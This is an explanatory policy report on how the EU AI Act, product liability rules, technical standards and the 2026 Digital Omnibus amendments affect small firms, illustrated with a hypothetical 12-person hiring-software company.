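In February 2024, two months after the deal, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that lobbying by Microsoft, Google and others had declined towards the end of the talks because Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft. Corporate Europe Observatory's article includes no reply from either company to that accusation.

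The evidence shows that two small companies had unusual access to governments that then argued their case, but not that they acted on Microsoft's behalf. Both developed foundation models and had their own reasons to oppose rules on such models, and the investment came after the deal. Still, start-ups can serve larger companies' interests without a hidden arrangement. On this issue, a 22-person model developer wanted much the same thing as Google, while a 12-person customer of either wanted the opposite. An appeal to the interests of "start-ups" or "SMEs" is therefore hard to assess without knowing which kind of firm would benefit.

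Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl later made a similar complaint about the Code. They concluded that large technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" from early in the drafting, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions*.

### Who pays for harm: the Product Liability Directive

Compliance duties apply before anything goes wrong, while liability law decides which firm pays afterwards. Margarete Rudzki of ZDH, the German crafts confederation and a member of SMEunited, gave Bathke the example in 2023 of an AI-powered garage door that malfunctions and injures the neighbour's child. Rudzki wanted lawmakers to settle who in the supply chain would be liable. This was ZDH's view, and no SMEunited position turned up on the directive, which answers much of this question.

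The directive revises product liability rules from 1985, under which a manufacturer pays for damage from a defective product even if it was not negligent. Courts and scholars had long disputed whether software counted as a product. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* explains that the new text counts all software, including any AI, as a product. The child's family could claim against the maker of the door or, if the software was defective, against the company that supplied it. A craft firm that substantially modified the door outside the manufacturer's control would also count as a manufacturer.

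The directive also makes claims easier to prove. Under the proposal, as described in *New Product Liability Directive* (De Luca, 2023), a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence once the claim is plausible. The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules or if it obviously malfunctioned. It can also presume a link between the defect and the damage where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions, but a small firm that relies on another company's model may lack the evidence to do so.

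Normally, a manufacturer that has compensated a victim can recover money from the supplier of the faulty component. The directive lets the manufacturer waive that right by contract if the supplier is a software maker with fewer than 50 staff that also meets the financial limits for a small enterprise. The 12-person company could ask for this waiver when it sells a component to a large manufacturer, but the manufacturer can refuse, and the victim can still sue the small company directly. The provision also does not help when the small company builds a large developer's model into its own product.

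The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It excludes free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it would not help a job applicant who suffered discrimination.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

A second directive, which the Commission proposed on the same day in September 2022, would have covered such cases. It dealt with claims under national law in which the victim has to prove fault. A rejected applicant would have had to show that the 12-person company had breached a relevant duty, for example on training data, and that the software's output had caused the damage. The court would have presumed that the breach had influenced the output if this was reasonably likely. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk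 systems.

SMEunited sought changes to the proposed AI liability directive rather than its withdrawal. It argued that the directive should take better account of companies' different sizes and resources, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Artificial intelligence liability directive* (2023). It also objected that the proposal relied on an AI Act still under negotiation, which left unclear which systems the liability rules would cover and what companies would have to disclose.

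Eurochambres saw advantages in the proposed AI Liability Directive for businesses harmed by AI systems, because they could have claimed under it, whereas only private individuals can claim under the Product Liability Directive. But in *European Commission's proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive (AILD)* (2023), it criticised the disclosure rules, which would have let people demand evidence before bringing a claim and from companies they were not suing. Eurochambres wanted liability to fall on whoever in the supply chain could best prevent the harm. In *Focus Group AI*, its page on the proposal, the DIGITAL SME Alliance called a harmonised legal framework essential.

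Larger business groups wanted the proposed AI Liability Directive dropped. DIGITALEUROPE called it "simply not needed" in its *Statement on the AI Liability Directive* (2024), arguing that the Product Liability Directive already covered AI. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU (AmCham EU) warned in its *Joint statement* (2025) that overlapping rules would add complexity and hinder innovation. The two directives do overlap on physical injury, but not on discrimination, which the Product Liability Directive leaves out.

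In its work programme for 2025, the Commission said it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so in October 2025 (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*). Responding to the programme on 12 February 2025, SMEunited welcomed plans to simplify digital laws but did not mention the directive, so the response does not show whether it supported the withdrawal (*Simplification first* (2025)).

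*When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* (Nannini, 2025) argues that the withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive hurts the small firms it was supposed to help. Without common rules, a company that sells across the EU faces 27 national systems with different requirements for evidence and proof. A large company can absorb the legal costs, while a start-up may decide not to enter some countries. The law firm Simmons & Simmons writes in *AI Liability Directive* that risk shifts downstream from large technology companies to SMEs.

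Nannini's reasoning is plausible for a firm that sells in many countries, but the numbers behind it are weak because they concern other laws. One is a finding that the EU's data protection regulation reduced small firms' profits by 8.5%, against 8.1% for companies on average. That regulation is a single EU law, so its cost is poor evidence for the cost of 27 different ones. The withdrawn directive would also have set only a minimum, so countries could have kept rules that favoured claimants more. The 12-person company would still have needed legal advice in each country where it sold its software, and its rejected applicants would have found it easier to win their claims.

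## Technical standards, deadlines and the 2026 amendments

A small firm that knows its duties under the AI Act must still work out how to meet them. For example, the Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure or test. Technical standards supply such details, but they were so late that their absence became the main argument for postponing the high-risk rules.

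### How a harmonised standard comes about

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. A firm that follows one gets a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers. For AI there are five steps:

1. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write standards on certain subjects. The European Commission did this in May 2023, before the Act was final, and set a deadline of April 2025.
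2. The two organisations' joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the text. About 200 people registered for its November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), published by the European trade union confederation.
3. The draft goes out for a public enquiry. As Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, explains, participating countries have 12 weeks to vote and comment. Seventeen partner and liaison organisations, including ETUC, can also comment.
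4. The countries normally vote again on the corrected text.
5. The Commission checks the published standard against the Act and, if it is satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the presumption of conformity depends on this citation.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided that AI standards could skip the second vote if the enquiry went well. This saves months, but according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), JTC 21 addresses comments on such a draft only in the next version of the standard, which makes the enquiry less useful for correcting mistakes. If a small firm's representative objects that a test needs equipment only large companies own, the first version may still include the test. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary.

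The process has also drawn criticism for its lack of openness. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make it more transparent.

### What a missing standard costs

Suppose the 12-person company has to show that its hiring software is accurate enough. If there is a harmonised standard, the company can buy it, run the tests and record the results. Otherwise it must devise its own method, probably pay a consultant to defend that method, and perhaps start again if an authority disagrees or the eventual standard uses a different test. A large company has the same problem, but it can afford to send its own experts to the drafting committee and learn early what the standard is likely to require.

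Some manufacturers also need standards to avoid an outside assessment. EU product law sometimes lets a manufacturer assess its own product if it has followed harmonised standards. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which amended the AI Act, keeps this option for products containing high-risk AI, but only if the manufacturer has also applied either harmonised standards covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or common specifications, the Commission's substitute for them. Until one of these exists, the manufacturer has to pay an outside body. Renda and colleagues expected this to cost up to €23,000 for their model system.

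The first finished standard covers the quality-management system, the most expensive item in that study. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication on 30 July 2026. Small Business Standards had asked in 2021 for the law to build on ISO 9001, but Smith points out that "quality" in the new standard means compliance with the whole Act. So a firm certified to ISO 9001 will probably have to extend its system.

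Publication is only the fourth step, so EN 18286 gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it. Other standards are further behind. The draft on cybersecurity went to enquiry only in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists its publication for January 2027.

### Small Business Standards

In 1996 UEAPME, as SMEunited was then called, created an office called NORMAPME to represent small firms in this work. NORMAPME had the Commission's support and stopped operating in 2013. Small Business Standards, which receives funding from the EU and the EFTA countries, now has that role.

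Small Business Standards' *Annual Report 2025* counts 22 member associations and 75 experts, who cover 290 technical bodies. That is almost four bodies per expert, and the bodies' subjects range from lifts to protective clothing, so AI can get only a small share of the experts' time.

Their main tool is the SME Compatibility Test, a questionnaire on whether a standard suits small firms. Since 2023 the experts have had to apply it to every draft under enquiry in their technical bodies, and they completed 93 valid tests in 2025. A stricter version, launched in December 2025, gives more weight to compliance costs and to references to other standards, which a firm may also have to buy. It can also flag a critical flaw in an otherwise acceptable standard.

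On the AI Act, Small Business Standards wanted faster standards without reducing SME involvement. These aims conflict when the quickest way to save time is to postpone corrections, as CEN and CENELEC decided to do. The four technical achievements that Small Business Standards highlights for 2025 concern radio systems, building data, breathing apparatus, and windows and doors. It also joined SMEunited and the builders' confederation EBC in replying to the consultation on revising the EU's standardisation law.

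### Late standards become the case for delay

CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline. The Commission set a new one for August 2026, the month in which the high-risk duties were due to start. Its timetable projected delivery in the third or fourth quarter of that year. Even if the standards had arrived on schedule, firms would have had no time to read them before they had to comply.

On 8 October 2025, SMEunited issued a statement on the Apply AI Strategy, the Commission's plan to spread the use of AI. SMEunited asked for guidelines on how the AI Act fits with other digital laws, which Salminen, then its president, called "urgently needed", and for practical AI training in vocational schools as well as universities. It did not ask for a delay, though the DIGITAL SME Alliance was already arguing for one that month.

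On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing some of the Act's deadlines. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) blamed the lack of standards and guidance, and governments' delays in naming the authorities and assessment bodies. The Commission had received 513 replies to a call for evidence on its wider digital package, and 106 SMEs had answered a separate survey. That is a tiny sample of Europe's small firms, but the lack of standards was clear without the survey.

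SMEunited welcomed the proposal the next day. In EUbusiness' *SMEunited commends pragmatic approach in the Digital Package to ensure SME readiness* (2025), Salminen said the proposal showed that the Commission understood that SMEs need "clear rules and adapted tools" before they start working on compliance. Much of the statement concerned other parts of the package, including a separate omnibus on data protection, data access and cyber incident reporting. SMEunited opposed a complete reopening of the EU's data protection law and liked the idea of a single place to report incidents. The 2026 AI law does not include those changes.

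### What the amended law contains

The Commission wanted to link the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards or other support, with latest possible dates in case these never came. Confartigianato supported the link and wanted the standards published well before the duties began. Parliament and the Council dropped the link and made the latest possible dates the fixed start dates. Firms therefore get the longest delay on offer and a date they can plan for, but the duties will start then even if the standards are not ready.

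Negotiators had expected to agree on the amendments in late April 2026 but still disagreed about the products in Annex I, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They reached a deal in May. Parliament approved the text on 16 June, as recorded in the Council of the EU's *Risultati della prima lettura del Parlamento europeo* (2026), and the Council followed on 29 June. The law was published on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). It entered into force on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), six days before the high-risk duties were originally due to start. By then, small firms that had prepared on time had spent money more than a year earlier than necessary.

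| Subject | AI Act of 2024 | After the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for Annex III systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| National sandboxes open | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Simplified quality management | Microenterprises | All SMEs without partner or linked companies |
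| Simplified technical documentation | SMEs | SMEs and small mid-caps |
| Lower maximum fines | SMEs | SMEs, and small mid-caps except for banned practices |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Firms must ensure a sufficient level | Firms must support its development |

The change to quality management matters most to the 12-person company, which was too large for the original relief. It now qualifies if it is independent, but generally not if a larger company owns a quarter of its shares. How much it will save depends on which parts of the quality management system a small firm can simplify. The Commission must specify these in guidelines, but the amended law sets no date for them.

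Two other changes are smaller than the Commission had proposed. The Commission wanted to remove firms' general duty to ensure that their staff understand AI, and to make governments and itself responsible for promoting that knowledge. Confartigianato supported this on the condition that public training programmes replaced the duty. The final text keeps a weaker duty for every provider and deployer, but does not require them to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level of understanding.

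The Commission also wanted to abolish registration for systems that serve a sensitive use but that their makers don't consider high-risk. Lawmakers kept the requirement and only shortened the form, so the maker of a program that converts CVs into a common format, for example, must still register it.

National sandboxes will now open at least four months before the duties for hiring software begin. Under the original timetable, both would have started on the same day. Four months is still short for a firm that has to apply, agree a plan, run tests and then change its product.

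The German crafts confederation ZDH worried instead that one central sandbox would be too remote for craft firms. In its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), ZDH asked for access without application hurdles and pointed to 16 publicly funded AI labs in Baden-Württemberg that could reach far more firms. EU law still requires only one sandbox per country.

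The AI Office may also open an EU-level sandbox and give priority access to SMEs and small mid-caps. It would cover systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. The 12-person company could not use it for its hiring software, which is built on an American model.

An older rule, which the amendment clarifies, may help the company more than any sandbox. If the company lawfully sells its software before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same version without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. This gives the company a reason to launch early, although software that never changes soon loses customers. For systems meant for public authorities, the duties apply from 2 August 2030 even without a design change. Confartigianato objected that public bodies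 should not get more time, because they have more resources than small firms and often use AI in riskier ways.

### The dispute over small mid-caps

Confartigianato also objected to the growing tendency to treat small mid-caps like small firms. It argued that a company with several hundred staff has very different finances and organisation from a small firm, so the rules should reflect each firm's real capacity. SMEunited took a milder position in February 2026, accepting the category so long as it did not draw on resources meant for SMEs. The European Parliament and Council of the EU justified the extension by arguing that small mid-caps face administrative burdens similar to those of SMEs, and that firms should not suddenly face the rules for large companies when they outgrow the SME limits.

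Under the extension, a small mid-cap's maximum fine for most breaches of the high-risk duties is the lower of €15 million and 3% of turnover, as it is for an SME. For a small mid-cap with 400 staff and a turnover of €100 million, the maximum falls from €15 million to €3 million.

For banned practices, such as social scoring, the caps on fines are €35 million and 7% of turnover. A small mid-cap still faces the higher amount, so the same company could be fined up to €35 million. An SME with a turnover of €50 million would face at most €3.5 million for the same breach, so the maximum fine still rises tenfold when a firm outgrows the SME limits.

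Lower fines for a 400-person company do not directly harm a 12-person one, though they may reduce its competitive advantage somewhat. Confartigianato's objection is stronger where firms compete for something scarce, such as an official's time or a place in the EU-level sandbox. Lawmakers partly avoided this problem by leaving unchanged the article that reserves priority access to national sandboxes and lower assessment fees for SMEs, and by not extending simplified quality management to small mid-caps.

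### Duties that customers pass on by contract

Confartigianato used the term "liability dumping" for contracts in which large companies shift their own compliance duties onto smaller suppliers. For instance, a supermarket chain that buys the hiring software might require the 12-person company to pay any fine the chain receives for failing to supervise the software. The company has no control over the chain's staff, but it may accept the clause to win the order. Confartigianato wanted minimum guarantees, including standard EU contract clauses, on the principle that the party in control should be responsible.

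The amendment contains no such protection against customers, but it strengthens a small provider's position towards its own suppliers. Article 25, which requires a written agreement between provider and supplier, now names AI models. Authorities can fine either side for breaking this duty, up to the same limits as for most other breaches. For a large American model developer, a fine of 3% of worldwide turnover is a serious threat. The 12-person company's maximum fine is much lower.

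If another firm turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must now share technical documentation and known weaknesses, and allow access for testing where relevant. Providers that have clearly ruled out high-risk uses remain exempt, so the bakery with its chatbot may still get no help. These duties start only when the other high-risk duties do.

Craft associations had a related concern about fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a firm's own data. ZDH wanted guidelines to confirm that a workshop does not become a provider by adapting an AI system to its own work within the system's intended purpose. Confartigianato asked for the same protection for small IT firms that fine-tune models with a customer's data. It argued that the Act makes such a firm a provider if it installs a model on the customer's server, but only a deployer if it fine-tunes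 through a large foreign developer's online service.

That contrast is too sharp, because a firm that sells a high-risk system under its own name is the system's provider wherever the model runs. But small IT firms may avoid local installations because it is uncertain when they count as providers. The amendment does not change the definition of a provider, so clarification depends on the Commission's guidelines.

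### Time gained and problems left

Machinery got the largest exemption. The AI Act's high-risk duties no longer apply directly to AI in machines. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the EU's machinery rules that provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, to apply by 2 August 2028. A small machine builder will then have one main law to follow instead of two. Until the Commission writes the requirements, builders and the workers who use their machines won't know exactly what they will be.

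Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels only bought time. In Raposo's view, the Act's underlying problem is that it demands too much of high-risk systems. The Commission described its amendments as technical, carried out no impact assessment and said they would not affect the substantive requirements. The 12-person company's basic duties therefore stay the same.

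Even so, simplified quality management and the new fines for uncooperative suppliers give some small firms benefits beyond extra time. The European Commission estimated that its proposal could save businesses, authorities and the public €297 million to €433 million. Renda and colleagues expected the whole Act to cost less than that in 2022, between €131 million and €345 million. The two estimates cover different groups and activities, but the comparison suggests that at least one is far from accurate.

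How much the extra time helps firms depends mainly on when the standards are ready. If the cybersecurity standard appears in January 2027 as planned, firms will have less than 11 months to apply it before the duties for hiring software begin, and the Commission's review will take up part of that time. The amended law says only that the Commission should have standards and guidance in place in time.
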